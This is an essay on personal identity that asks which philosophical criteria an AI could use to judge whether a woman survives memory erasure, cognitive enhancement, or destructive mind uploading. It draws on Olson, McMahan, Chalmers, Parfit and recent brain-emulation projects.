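# What an AI should count as preserving a person when asked to transform them

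## The three requests and what survival could mean

Philosophers of personal identity study what makes someone at one time the same person as someone at another. Many of their best-known cases are imaginary, such as swapped brains and minds copied into machines. Such cases become practical once people can ask an AI system to alter their minds, because the AI then has to work out whether the person who asked will still exist afterward.

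Suppose Ana, an adult who understands what she is asking for, makes three requests of an AI. First, a man assaulted her some years ago, and she wants the AI to remove the memory. Second, she wants it to improve her memory and reasoning far beyond their present level over a year. Third, she wants it to scan her brain, destroying it in the process, and run the result as an upload, a computer system that comes from a particular brain and is meant to continue that person's mind. *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) describes this route to an upload and another, which replaces the brain part by part.

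Ana attaches the same condition to each request: she must still be herself afterwards. The memory and enhancement requests seem to meet it easily, because a living woman with Ana's face and brain gets up from the chair, and the staff at her bank would accept her as Ana. The scan is a harder case because it leaves a dead body and a running program.

### Four questions in one

"Is it still her?" runs together four questions, and the answers can differ.

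One is about numerical identity, which means being one and the same individual. Two new phones of the same model are exactly alike but are still two phones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* calls this the persistence question and warns that the everyday phrase "the same person" usually means something else. Its example is a woman called Baffles who loses much of her memory or changes dramatically in character. Her friends may call her a different person, but that presupposes that Baffles still exists and has changed. So if Ana's sister complains after the year of enhancement that Ana "isn't the same person any more", she has granted that Ana survived.

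The sister's complaint is about what makes Ana the individual she is. In *The Constitution of Selves*, first published in 1996, Schechtman (2018) contrasts an amnesia victim with a confused adolescent, both of whom ask "Who am I?" The amnesiac wants to know which person he is, while the adolescent already knows that and wants to know what she stands for. What the adolescent is looking for is usually called *narrative identity*. *Personal Identity Theory*, a bioethics chapter, describes it as a person's implicit autobiography, central values and attachments to particular people and roles. Removing the memory of the assault could damage Ana's narrative identity without affecting her numerical identity. If she changed her job and dropped half her friends because of the assault, she would wake up with the new job and the remaining friends and not know why.

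What matters in survival is whatever relation to a future person justifies caring about that person as one cares about oneself. Philosophers often test for this relation by asking about future pain. In the encyclopedia's version, surgeons are about to put your brain into someone else's head, and the resulting person will suffer terribly unless you or that other person pays beforehand. If you are both entirely selfish, who should pay? In Ana's version, an upload faces a month of agony unless she pays today. Derek Parfit, the philosopher most associated with this question, argued that identity is not what matters, so Ana could have a selfish reason to pay even if the upload is strictly somebody else. Others hold that identity itself is what matters. If Parfit was right, an AI that shows Ana the upload would not be numerically her has not, by that alone, given her a reason to refuse it.

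The last question is whether anyone there is conscious. A program might talk like Ana and feel nothing, in which case the other three questions hardly arise, but they remain even if it is conscious. In *Personal Identity and Uploading*, Walker asks the reader to grant that the computers think, are conscious and have rights, and that the scan loses no information. It is still an open question whether the process has preserved you or only made a very good copy. Survival may also not require consciousness, since on some views a human being in an irreversible vegetative state continues to exist with no mental life.

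Rival theories of personal identity tie survival to the living body or brain, to memory and character, or to a life story. These theories are mostly about numerical identity, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that many discussions leave it unclear which question they are addressing. If an AI tells Ana "yes, it will still be you" without saying which question it is answering, it has told her very little.

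### What preservation is, and how anyone would find out

A second, equally damaging confusion is between a *criterion*, which states what preservation consists in, and a *verification standard*, which states what evidence the AI must have before it may conclude that the person was preserved. The encyclopedia illustrates the difference with fingerprints. A court may rightly decide from matching prints that you are the burglar, but being you does not consist in having those prints, since you could lose all your fingers and survive, and somebody else could have prints just like yours.

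Whether more evidence would help depends on the kind of disagreement. In a case from Bernard Williams, someone erases Charlie's memories and replaces them with accurate memories of the life of Guy Fawkes. People who know all the facts can still disagree about whether the memories make him Fawkes or the body makes him Charlie. No scan or interview would settle this, because they disagree about the criterion. Similarly, two doctors who disagree about whether Ana still remembers her childhood can ask her, but if they agree on every fact about the upload and still disagree about whether it is Ana, no further test would resolve their disagreement.

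Tests also produce both false positives and false negatives. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model trained on a person's diary that convincingly reproduces the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood event the diary leaves out, the model will most likely make up something plausible, because a diary holds far less information than the writer's brain. A system that contains nothing of Ana except her prose would therefore pass a quiz drawn from her diaries, and Ana herself might fail the same quiz if she were still groggy an hour after a procedure.

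Some criteria for survival are much harder to check than others. If all that matters is having the same living brain, continuous observation and a hospital wristband are nearly enough. Consciousness is far harder to verify. In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, the neuroscientist Caitlin Lienkaemper points out that no theory of consciousness is complete enough to justify trusting any measurement of it, and that a measure that worked on human brains might not work on machines. An AI that requires proof of continued consciousness will refuse every upload until there is a measurement it can trust. That policy might be correct, but it would result from how much evidence the AI demands, and Ana should not mistake it for a finding that uploads aren't conscious.

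### What is possible at present

Nobody can yet do what Ana asks in any of the three cases, though the distance varies a great deal.

So far, editing a person's memory means weakening it. In 2009 Merel Kindt and colleagues in Amsterdam gave volunteers propranolol, a blood-pressure drug, before reminding them of a picture they had learned to associate with electric shocks. The next day the picture no longer made them startle more than usual, but they still knew it had been paired with shocks. Other groups have not always repeated the effect. Even when it works, the drug removes some of the fear but leaves the knowledge, which is what Ana asked to lose.

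Enhancement has produced modest results so far. In 2018 Robert Hampson and colleagues stimulated the hippocampus, a structure needed for forming memories, in epilepsy patients who already had electrodes there for medical reasons. The stimulation used patterns from each patient's own brain activity, and scores on memory tasks rose by roughly a third. Brain-computer interfaces are mostly meant to give paralysed people a way to act. Neuralink put its first implant into a patient in January 2024, and he learned to move a cursor by thought. Neither result is close to a lasting, general improvement in reasoning.

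Human uploading does not exist. The leading proposal for it is whole brain emulation, a computer model that reproduces the internal causal workings of a brain as well as its behaviour. Zanichelli and colleagues contrast this with a simulation, which need only match the outputs. An emulation requires a recording of the brain's activity, a map of its wiring and a model that uses both. No method has yet recorded the individual spikes of more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. To map wiring at the level of single synapses, researchers fix dead tissue and cut it into very thin sections, so the destruction in Ana's request is part of the current method. The estimated cost of mapping has fallen from $16,500 per neuron for the first complete map of a worm's nervous system to about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. A human brain has tens of billions of neurons, so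 even at $100 per neuron the map would cost trillions of dollars, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace. Zanichelli and colleagues survey the engineering and state that they do not address consciousness or the preservation of personality, so their survey does not cover Ana's condition.

In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fruit fly that walks, grooms itself and feeds, and its chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced that the company had uploaded a fly. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that contact with virtual sugar or dust activates the matching sensory neurons in a model of the fly's brain, which has about 140,000 highly simplified neurons wired according to a map of a real fly brain. After the model runs for 15 milliseconds, the software reads a handful of descending neurons, the cells that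 carry commands from brain to body, and turns their activity into instructions such as "turn" or "groom". Existing controllers for walking and grooming carry these out in a simulated body with 87 joints, and the loop starts again. The company acknowledges that learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing, and that the visual activity hardly affects what the fly does.

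Critics objected to the word "upload". *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an essay published within weeks, argues that a short script (if dust, groom; if sugar, feed; otherwise walk) could replace the brain model and the video would look much the same. *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, by the Carboncopies Foundation, whose own work is on brain emulation, adds that a body so well trained could make even random signals look like fly behaviour. The foundation wants the internal activity to match a living fly's, and it asks whether the system carries the memories or connection strengths of one individual. If it doesn't, the result is a generic model. Andregg replied that uploading comes in levels. Fidelity surely does come in degrees, but a demonstration that would look the same without the brain model cannot establish any degree of it. The episode is a warning about verification in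 Ana's case, because familiar behaviour is the evidence her family would find most moving, and a trained body or voice can supply it by itself.

Timelines also call for caution. According to The Verge's *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026), Eon wants to fully emulate a mouse brain within two years, but researchers cited by the McGovern Institute expect just mapping the mouse brain to take another 10 to 15 years.

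A much larger effort began on 2 November 2026, when Stanford University launched its Digital Brain Project. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years and train an AI model to predict brain activity. Nine days after the launch, Chan's *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* (2026) reported that the team was still waiting for ethics approval to recruit participants. Scanners outside the skull cannot pick out single neurons. The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) proposes that a model forced to fit several kinds of recording at once could reach a finer resolution than any of them, but the project has not yet tested this. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate*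 (2026) describes neuroscientists as split on whether such models will explain how brains work. The project trains one model across many people. It might someday help to compare Ana's brain before and after a change, but it does not attempt to continue any particular person.

The option available to Ana today is a "mindclone", a software avatar meant to stand in for a person. MIT Technology Review's *Six wild ideas for perpetuating your mind* (2026) lists mindclones as "available in unconscious formats". They closely resemble the diary model.

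### Adviser, operator, examiner

If the technology arrives, Ana's AI could deal with her before, during and after a change, and her condition would require something different of it at each stage.

Before the transformation, the AI is an adviser. No changed person exists yet, so it can only forecast, and help Ana find out which of the four questions she is asking. Once someone explains numerical identity to her, she may not care about it as long as whoever wakes up loves her children and finishes her book, or she may care about nothing else. The adviser is also the last one who can question Ana while she certainly exists, and anything it doesn't record can't be used for comparison later.

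As operator, the AI makes the change, and the three requests give it different amounts of freedom to adjust or stop. Enhancement takes a year, so the AI can proceed in small steps, check the result and stop. The risk is that Ana would approve every step, leaving the AI to notice when the steps add up to something she never agreed to. Memory removal requires judgment about what to cut. Ana's memory of the assault is tied to her memories of a street, a police interview and the friend who drove her home, and Ana has not said how many of these the AI may also remove. The destructive scan cannot be safely interrupted, because once the first slices are gone, stopping kills her and produces no upload.

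Afterwards the AI acts as an examiner and has to say whether Ana was preserved. Other people will act on its answer, such as a court deciding whether the upload may sign her contracts or a clinic deciding whether to treat the next patient. A bad result after an enhancement might still lead someone to undo part of the change, but after the scan it would come too late to help Ana. Most of the examining for an upload would therefore have to be done on earlier cases, and there are no earlier cases for the first person uploaded.

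A single system could fill all three roles, which is worrying because it would be judging work it had recommended and carried out. It would also be interviewing someone whose mind it had just altered, and it may have changed how content she is with the outcome. Ana has good reason to insist that someone else do the examination.

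## Continuity of the brain and of consciousness

The simplest standard the AI could adopt is that Ana survives as long as the right thing continues. Philosophers who take this approach disagree about whether that thing is the whole living animal, the regions of the brain that produce consciousness, or the stream of experience. These normally continue together, so nobody has to choose between them, but they can separate once someone starts taking her brain apart.

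### The living animal

Olson argues in *An Argument for Animalism* (2003) that each of us is a human animal. He reasons that a human animal is sitting in your chair and thinking, and that you are the only thinking thing in your chair, so you are that animal. To avoid the conclusion, you would have to deny that the animal exists, that it thinks, or that you are the thinker in your chair.

An animal does not need a mind to persist. Every human animal starts out as an embryo that cannot think, and some end up in a permanent vegetative state. An AI that applied this standard would monitor vital signs such as breathing, circulation and temperature, and would not need to ask Ana anything.

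Brain transplants are a problem for this view. In a case from *The Metaphysics of Brain Death* (McMahan 1995), surgeons move a man's brain into the body of his identical twin, whose own brain was beyond repair. The person who wakes up has the first man's memories and character and believes he is that man, and most people agree with him. But the surgeons moved only an organ, not a whole animal. Olson accepts this description and grants that a well-told story will get most people to say you would go with your transplanted cerebrum, but he thinks they are wrong.

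Ventilators have also sustained the bodies of pregnant women for months after whole-brain death, until doctors could deliver the babies. McMahan finds it implausible that those babies grew inside corpses, and concludes that the organism was alive although the woman no longer existed. If Olson is right that the woman is the organism, an AI could destroy Ana's cerebrum, keep the rest of her alive on a ward and truthfully report that it had preserved her. That report would be useless to someone who wants to know whether she will wake up.

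### The working brain

McMahan proposes that each of us is essentially a mind, and that a mind lasts as long as enough of the cerebral hemispheres survives that it could generate consciousness with the right support.

The phrase "with the right support" matters for some comas. A structure in the brainstem called the reticular formation acts roughly as an on-off switch for consciousness. If a lesion destroys it, the patient never wakes, since doctors cannot repair or replace it. But the hemispheres, where McMahan locates the mind, may be intact, so he holds that the person is still there but cannot be woken. If the hemispheres are destroyed, in his view, the person is gone. Even if surgeons installed perfect duplicates, the mind that woke up would be a new one.

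An AI using this standard would examine tissue and pay little attention to behaviour. It would count a silent patient with healthy hemispheres as preserved, but not a talkative one whose hemispheres were duplicates. It would also need a rule about repairs. Healthy brains constantly replace their molecules, so defenders of this view have to permit some replacement of matter, usually on the condition that it is slow.

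### The stream of experience

Suppose Ana listens to a song without interruption while the AI rewrites her memories. It is hard to believe that she ceased to exist partway through. In *Consciousness as a guide to personal persistence*, Dainton and Bayne use this kind of thought to build an account of identity based on phenomenal continuity, the way each moment of felt experience runs into the next, rather than on the survival of beliefs, memories and intentions. Dainton similarly argues in *The Phenomenal Self* that we can easily imagine surviving even the most dramatic psychological changes as long as the stream of consciousness continues.

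If Ana's survival required her stream of consciousness to continue, though, she would die every night in dreamless sleep and whenever she had a general anaesthetic. Dainton (2015), in *From Phenomenal Selves to Hyperselves*, therefore prefers to say that we are beings with the *capacity* to be conscious. Ana still has this capacity while she sleeps, since a loud enough noise would wake her.

Wiley (2019) argues in *The Stream of Consciousness and Personal Identity* that the brain's continued activity during sleep and anaesthesia can't rescue the literal stream, because people have survived without such activity. His example is people who drowned in freezing water and were revived after their bodies had cooled to about 13°C. A brain effectively goes silent at around 21°C, so these patients had no measurable brain activity for a while, yet nobody treats them as replacements for the people who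 fell in. Wiley thinks appealing to a capacity is a reasonable way to bridge such gaps, though he prefers to appeal to memory.

Comas are harder for the capacity view. A drug-induced coma presumably leaves the capacity in place and only stops Ana from using it. But suppose an injury damages the tissue that generates her consciousness, so that no stimulus could wake her for a week, and then the tissue heals. On a strict reading, Ana died and somebody else woke up. A defender can loosen the rule to include brains that would recover if left alone, but then Ana's survival oddly depends on whether her own cells or a surgeon made the repair. Loosening it again to include any brain that a minor repair would restore gives the right answer for most comas, but leaves unclear how much repair counts as minor.

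None of this is easy to monitor. An EEG measures electrical activity, but a capacity concerns what the brain *would* do, which the AI can only infer from the state of the tissue. So as long as Ana's brain is biological, the AI would examine much the same scans under the stream view and McMahan's view. The two views give different guidance when silicon replaces the tissue.

### Replacing a brain piece by piece

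Chalmers describes a procedure in which a tiny device attaches itself to a neuron, learns how it behaves and then takes over its function. Other devices do the same until no neurons remain. He assumes that every device does this perfectly, so the finished system is a *functional duplicate* of the brain, meaning that its parts respond to every input as the originals would and its behaviour is the same. During the procedure, Ana's consciousness could vanish suddenly, fade out or stay.

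If consciousness vanishes when one particular component is replaced, we can repeat the procedure and replace that component in ten smaller pieces. Consciousness then either fades across the ten replacements, which is the fading option, or vanishes at one of them, and we can divide that piece too. If it never fades, we eventually reach a case where replacing one neuron, or something smaller, switches off a whole conscious mind, which Chalmers thinks is extremely unlikely.

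If Ana's consciousness instead faded gradually, she might see only in black and white halfway through. She would still name every colour correctly and insist that nothing had changed, because we assume her behaviour is what it would have been anyway. She would be conscious yet massively wrong about her own experience. Chalmers finds this implausible too, so he concludes that she most likely stays fully conscious throughout.

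Chalmers presents this as an argument from plausibility. Someone who thinks consciousness depends on living cells can reply that they would expect a person whose neurons had been replaced with silicon to be wrong about her own experience. Neurons may also do something that no computation can reproduce, in which case the perfect stand-ins are impossible. Chalmers predicts that people will come to accept their partly uploaded friends and relatives as conscious. He is probably right, but people would accept them whether or not they were conscious. The AI could not settle the matter by questioning Ana during the procedure either, because she would give the same answers in all three cases.

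Even if consciousness stays, it might belong to someone exactly like Ana and not to Ana herself. So Chalmers gives a separate argument about identity. He imagines replacing 1 percent of a man's brain with silicon each month for 100 months. After the first month he is surely the same man, and after each later month he is surely the same man he was the month before. If A is B and B is C, then A is C, so the wholly silicon man at the end is the man who started.

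Anyone who rejects this has to say that some 1 percent step ended his existence, and the step could be as small as a single neuron. Neurons die in everyone's brain, so people might be ceasing to exist in ordinary life without knowing it. The alternative is to say that survival comes in degrees, so that the man at month 100 is only slightly the original. Chalmers replies that the ordinary turnover of matter in our brains would then be slowly killing us too. I think that reply is incomplete, because ordinary turnover replaces living matter with living matter. Olson considers this difference decisive. He says that if an animal's leg is replaced with a metal one, the animal gets smaller and has something inorganic attached to it. By the same reasoning, a silicon cerebrum would never become part of Ana, though she might live on as an animal with a very large prosthesis.

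In Chalmers's best version, the man stays awake while his neurons are replaced one at a time. Replacing one neuron does not interrupt his experience from one moment to the next. If his experience is never interrupted between moments, it is never interrupted at all, so he has a single stream of consciousness from beginning to end, and a single stream means a single person. Someone who accepts the stream view would find it very hard to disagree.

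### Whether speed matters

If Ana could survive this over years, she could presumably survive it over hours, minutes or even seconds. At the limit, the devices replace her whole brain at once, which looks a lot like destroying it and starting a copy. Chalmers leaves open whether this case is relevantly different from the slower ones. Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, say it is not. They assume that every procedure works perfectly and ends in the same physical object, down to the last atom, and then argue in two stages.

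Scan-and-copy seems to move a person across a room, while replacement seems to leave her where she is. But replacement involves some distance too. Each device sits some 10 to 100 microns from the neuron it replaces, so the neuron's function always moves a short way. Over a whole brain these moves add up to hundreds or even thousands of kilometres, but that total is misleading, just as it would be misleading to say that a stadium crowd had travelled 25 kilometres because everyone moved one seat to the left. Still, it would be odd if a person could survive a jump of 50 microns and not one of five metres.

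Wiley and Koene then consider the speed of replacement. If slow replacement saves Ana and instant replacement kills her, there must be either a sharp cutoff, where replacing slightly more neurons per second is fatal, or a blend, where some uploads are 30 percent Ana and 70 percent a newcomer although they match the other uploads atom for atom. They think neither makes sense, and that we should drop a connection between speed and identity that no measurement of the result could detect. They conclude that both procedures deserve the same verdict. They favour survival, but their argument is equally consistent with death in both cases.

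The obvious objection is that the same kind of small-step argument would "prove" that a single grain of sand is a heap. Wiley and Koene answer that everybody already agrees a grain is not a heap, whereas here people disagree about whether the two ends of the series differ at all. That reply is fair, but it also means that we cannot infer that the ends are the same from the lack of an obvious stopping point between them.

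A better reply challenges the stipulation. Two objects can match atom for atom but have different histories, and whether something is the individual you started with depends on its history. A perfect replica of your grandmother's wedding ring, for example, is not her ring. Chalmers thinks a pessimist about instant uploading should similarly say that the intermediate stages are what preserve identity. In gradual replacement, a working brain incorporates each new part and keeps working, whereas in scan-and-copy the brain stops and a description of it is used to build another.

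If 1 percent of the 86 billion neurons in Ana's brain are replaced with devices each day, the process takes 100 days. Even this gradual replacement is fast, at about 10,000 neurons per second. By day 50, half of her neurons are devices, and they have been exchanging signals with the other half for weeks. If she meets someone new that day, living cells and devices store the memory together. By the time the last neurons are replaced on day 100, they have worked alongside devices for months. If all the neurons are instead replaced at once, no device ever works alongside a neuron, and no part of the old brain is still running when the new one starts.

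The gradual replacement could also be done faster. At 1 percent per second it takes 100 seconds, and because a nerve impulse lasts about a thousandth of a second, each new batch still has time to exchange many signals with what remains of the original brain. At 1 percent per *microsecond*, the whole brain is replaced before a single impulse could finish, so the old and new parts never interact. This gives a reason to draw a line, though a blurred one, at the point where replacement is faster than the brain's own activity. It answers the objection that any speed limit would be arbitrary, but it does not prove that identity requires interaction.

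For a related reason, each step must be small enough to leave enough of Ana running to take in the new part, and a step that replaces 100 percent leaves nothing running. Parfit (1987) describes a range of cases in which exact duplicates replace some proportion of his cells, from none to all, and says that with 1 percent replaced the result would clearly still be him. Much larger steps may be survivable. Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by removing half the brain, and Wiley and Koene note that doctors and families say without hesitation that the patient survived.

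The physical standards therefore differ on how fast the AI may replace a brain. On Olson's view speed is irrelevant, since devices never become part of the animal. McMahan's tissue requirement suggests a pace close to the brain's natural turnover, and may not permit silicon at all. The stream view allows replacement in an hour, or perhaps a minute, provided experience continues. If the AI replaces Ana's brain in a minute while she listens to music, she seems to survive because her experience of the music continues. If she is under anaesthetic for that minute, the procedure looks much more like discarding one brain and installing another. But an anaesthetic surely can't determine whether she survives, so one of these judgements must be wrong, and defenders of the stream view have not agreed which.

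Wiley and Koene deliberately leave out the chance that something goes wrong, but an AI operator has to consider it. If it replaced 1 percent of Ana's neurons per day, it could discover a faulty batch on day three and stop with 97 percent of the originals still in place. That is a good reason to prefer gradual replacement, even for someone who accepts every step of Wiley and Koene's argument.

### Two cases against surviving an upload

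In Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019), the philosopher Susan Schneider discusses Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*, in which Jake Sullivan has an inoperable brain tumour and pays a company to transfer him into an android body. When the scan finishes, he is still lying in the scanner, still ill, while an android elsewhere believes it is Jake. Schneider concludes that having Jake's mental pattern is not enough to be Jake, because the android lacks the continuous path through space and time that the man in the scanner has. The android could be Jake only if Jake had leapt instantly from one place to another.

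Schneider goes too far when she extends this requirement to every kind of uploading, because a brain that devices replace inside the skull still follows a continuous path through space. Her requirement has more force against the scan. Wiley and Koene object that a mind has no location and so cannot jump, just as a novel doesn't travel when someone prints another copy. This objection works only if a person can have copies, as a novel can, and everyone who identifies Ana with an animal or a brain denies that. Jake's story is also harder to apply to Ana because he is still alive beside the android, while in her case no one would be left in the scanner.

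Hauskeller (2012), in *My Brain, My Mind, and I*, attacks this step-by-step reasoning. He responds to a story by the futurist Ray Kurzweil about another Jack, who gets cochlear implants, then visual and memory implants, and finally has his whole brain scanned into a computer. Kurzweil says Jack is the same old Jack throughout. Hauskeller compares this with cooling water one degree at a time, where the water stays liquid until it freezes at a definite point. A self might likewise survive many replacements and then disappear at a critical one.

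The analogy with freezing water shows that a critical point is possible, which is a fair objection to Chalmers, who finds it incredible that a tiny change could have so large an effect. But it doesn't show that a critical point is likely. Freezing is visible, and physics explains why it happens at the temperature it does. Nobody has proposed a reason why a self should end when 40 or 70 percent of the brain is silicon, and a functional duplicate shows no outward change at any stage.

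Hauskeller's other objection is stronger. Jack's implants altered an existing self, while the scan at the end tries to copy one. Hauskeller argues that only information can be copied, and a self is not information. Two people reading the same page may have identical thoughts for a minute, but they are still two people. This doesn't refute those who think persons are patterns, because they will reject the premise that a self is not information. But it does identify the weak point in Kurzweil's story, which ends a series of repairs with a copying step. Replacement done entirely inside the skull has no such step.

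Gäb, in *Should You Upload Your Mind?*, thinks there is a definite answer from the inside, since his experience will either continue after the scan or end. Nobody could tell which from the outside, because the upload will remember his past and say it is him, and if his experience has ended he won't be there to notice. Wiley disagrees that there is a fact to discover. He imagines a hospital that uses a 12°C cutoff to label one revived drowning patient an original and another a copy, but gets both temperatures wrong. Everyone, including the patients, believes the wrong labels for decades, and it makes no difference to anybody. Wiley concludes that there was nothing to be wrong about. That doesn't follow, because if a hospital swaps two babies and nobody ever finds out, there is still a fact about whose child is whose. Ana also has to decide before the scan, when hardly anything could matter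 more to her than whether her experience will continue.

Gäb would probably take the gamble himself, but he is imagining a man on his deathbed who has nothing to lose. Ana is healthy.

### What the physical standards imply for Ana

Removing the memory of the assault easily meets all three standards. The animal goes on breathing, the hemispheres go on working, and Ana could be awake and talking the whole time. The year of enhancement also meets them, provided it works by changing or adding to living tissue. Ana might end up with a new temperament, no memory of her childhood and no interest in her children, and she would still be the same individual by all three. Dainton regards this as a strength of his view, and for numerical identity it may be one. However, an AI relying on these standards alone could promise Ana that she will wake up but could not tell her what she will be like.

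Enhancement is no longer an easy case if it replaces the tissue that makes Ana conscious with chips, because it is then a form of gradual replacement. Schneider warns that people might end their conscious lives this way without knowing it. Chalmers is more hopeful, as long as the overhaul replaces one component at a time and each stage of her mind follows reasonably from the last. Whoever is right, the AI should keep a running record of how much of the original tissue remains, because no one can tell this from Ana's behaviour.

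The destructive scan fails to preserve the person on most versions of the continuity view. The animal dies. The hemispheres end up as thin slices, and on McMahan's view even perfect duplicates of them would support a new mind. The stream of consciousness stops, and the brain loses its capacity to restart it. The drowned patients also had a pause in consciousness, but they woke up when doctors warmed the same brain, so the pause itself is not the problem. The main dissenters think gradual replacement would save Ana and accept Wiley and Koene's argument that the scan should be judged the same way. Chalmers also leans towards thinking people survive destructive uploading, though he says he would hesitate before undergoing it.

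An AI that judged survival by physical continuity would therefore advise Ana to refuse the scan and wait for a method that gradually replaces her brain in place. She might not live to see one. Wiley, who thinks it is a mistake to prefer gradual methods, estimates that they could take centuries longer to develop than scanning.

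## Continuity of memory and character, and the problem of copies

On a psychological theory of identity, survival depends on memory, character, beliefs and plans. A woman who had Ana's brain but no longer knew or cared about Ana's children might therefore not be Ana. An AI applying this theory would spend most of its time interviewing and testing Ana, and would examine her brain only because it produces her answers.

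### From Locke to Parfit

In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, John Locke imagines a prince's soul moving into a cobbler's body and bringing the prince's awareness of his past life. Locke expects everyone to agree that the resulting person is the prince, and is answerable only for what the prince did. On the usual reading, Locke thought you are the person who did something in the past if you can remember doing it.

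Thomas Reid replied to Locke in 1785 with a story that Schneider (2008) uses in *Future Minds* against modern versions of Locke's theory. A schoolmaster flogs a boy for robbing an orchard. The boy becomes an officer, who captures an enemy flag and still remembers the flogging. The officer becomes a general, who remembers capturing the flag but has forgotten the flogging. By Locke's test, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, but the general is not the boy. That is impossible, because if A is B and B is C, then A is C.

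Removing Ana's memory of the assault would produce the same situation in an afternoon. The next day she would remember asking for the procedure, and when she asked for it she remembered the assault, but she would no longer remember the assault itself. By Locke's test she would no longer be the person the man assaulted, though a court trying him would rightly ignore this.

Reid concluded that memory cannot be what makes someone the same person. In *Memory*, he treats it as evidence that someone is the same person. People can know about events in their past without remembering them, as Reid knew which woman gave birth to him and nursed him. He also thought a person has no parts, so nobody could be partly the same person as someone in the past.

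In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) revised Locke's test. Besides memory, he counts other direct connections, such as the link between an intention and the later act that carries it out, or the persistence of a belief, desire or trait. He defines psychological connectedness as "the holding of particular direct psychological connections". Connectedness comes in degrees, since a person today might have several thousand such connections to the same person yesterday, or only one. He defines psychological continuity as "the holding of overlapping chains of strong connectedness". The general is therefore continuous with the boy through the officer, even if he remembers nothing of the boy's life.

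Parfit thinks no one can say precisely how much connectedness counts as strong. But he says there is enough if the number of direct connections over any day is "at least half" the number that nearly every real person has from one day to the next. The threshold applies to single days, so Ana can meet it even though she remembers little of what happened twenty years ago.

His full criterion is that a person today is the same person as someone in the past if and only if three conditions hold:

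1. The later person is psychologically continuous with the earlier one.
2. This continuity has the right kind of cause.
3. Nobody else is also psychologically continuous with the earlier person.

On this view, identity consists only in facts like these. The condition about causes has three versions. The Narrow version requires the normal cause, the Wide version accepts any reliable cause, and the Widest accepts any cause. Ana's upload would fail the Narrow version, because scanning is not how people normally keep their memories. It would pass the Wide version if the scanner were reliable, and the Widest even if the scanner had worked once by luck. People who agree that identity depends on psychology can therefore disagree about whether the upload would be Ana. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of professional philosophers that asked about teletransportation, which destroys a body and rebuilds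 it elsewhere from new matter. Among those who favoured a psychological view, 67 percent considered it survival and 22 percent death.

### Removing a memory and adding one

Suppose Ana has 5,000 direct connections to herself yesterday, which fits Parfit's "several thousand". Erasing her memory of the assault removes one, and may also remove others, such as her memories of the police interview and the drive home, her fear of a particular street and her intention to testify. If forty others go, she loses 41 connections, less than 1 percent of the total. She would have to lose about 2,500 overnight to reach Parfit's threshold. By this criterion, the AI would preserve Ana if it erased the memory, and even if it removed a good deal more than she asked.

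This verdict comes from counting connections without weighting them, which treats a memory of the assault as no more important than a memory of a breakfast. Parfit does say that connections vary in strength as well as number, so an AI could give more weight to memories that Ana often thinks about or that explain many of her choices, but he gives no scale for doing so. Schneider finds the same problem in practical cases. Deleting a few memories to cure someone of bad chess habits is probably harmless, and on a psychological theory deleting a whole childhood is clearly not. She asks about erasing a bad relationship, as the characters do in the film *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, and thinks the theory gives no clear answer.

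The AI should also not assume that memories are the most valuable connections. Parfit thinks a person could survive complete amnesia if enough else about them continued, and he would rather lose his memories than have surgery that gave him a different and obnoxious character. If erasing Ana's memory of the assault also made her reckless or cold, the change in character could matter more than the loss of the memory.

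Adding a memory raises a different problem. Parfit says that, in the ordinary sense of the word, I remember an experience only if I seem to remember it, I really had it, and my seeming to remember it depends in the normal way on my having had it. In his example, a climber is knocked unconscious in a fall and later learns from his companion what the companion shouted just before the fall. Years afterwards the climber seems to remember hearing the shout, and he did hear it. But people never remember the last few moments before such a blow, so his apparent memory comes from what his companion told him.

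Suppose the AI fills the gap in Ana's past with a memory of a quiet evening at home. If the evening never happened, she has a false belief that feels like a memory. If it did happen, and the AI built the memory from her sister's description, Ana is in the same position as the climber. Her apparent memory is accurate, but it doesn't come from her own experience of the evening. If the AI counted such memories as links to her earlier self, it could delete any number of her memories, write new ones to replace them, and still report that she was as connected to it as before.

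Accurate copies of other people's memories are also possible in principle. Parfit imagines that surgeons copy some of Paul's memory traces into Jane's brain. Jane has never been to Italy, but she now seems to remember seeing lightning strike a church tower in Venice. Paul did see this, and has kept the newspaper report. Parfit calls Jane's apparent memory a *quasi-memory*, which is like a memory except that the experience may have been someone else's. Jane is not Paul, because strong connectedness requires far more of these links.

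Parfit appeals to quasi-memory to answer an old objection that the theory is circular. If I can remember only my own experiences, then calling something a memory already assumes that I am the person who had the experience. Calling something a quasi-memory doesn't assume this, so he can use quasi-memory to define identity. Jane can tell that it was Paul who saw the lightning only because she knows about the surgery. She might never work out who had the experience behind some other quasi-memories, such as one of hearing a tune. The AI should therefore record every memory it writes into Ana, along with its source, and leave all of these memories out of the count.

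### Ten years of enhancement

Ana's second request was for a year of enhancement. Suppose it goes well and she asks for another round every year. Each round keeps 80 percent of her direct links to the year before and replaces the rest with new beliefs, interests and habits. The figure is invented, and we would need measurements of ordinary people to say how unusual it is. If old and new links are equally likely to be lost, the share of her original links that survives after n rounds is 0.8ⁿ.

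| Rounds completed | Links kept from the year before | Links kept from before the first round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 80% | 51% |
| 5 | 80% | 33% |
| 10 | 80% | 11% |

Continuity never comes close to breaking. Even if each round took effect overnight, Ana would keep 80 percent of her links, well above the half that continuity requires. If a round were spread evenly over the year, she would lose only about 0.06 percent a day. By Parfit's criterion the woman at the end is Ana, although she has lost nearly nine-tenths of her links to the woman who first asked.

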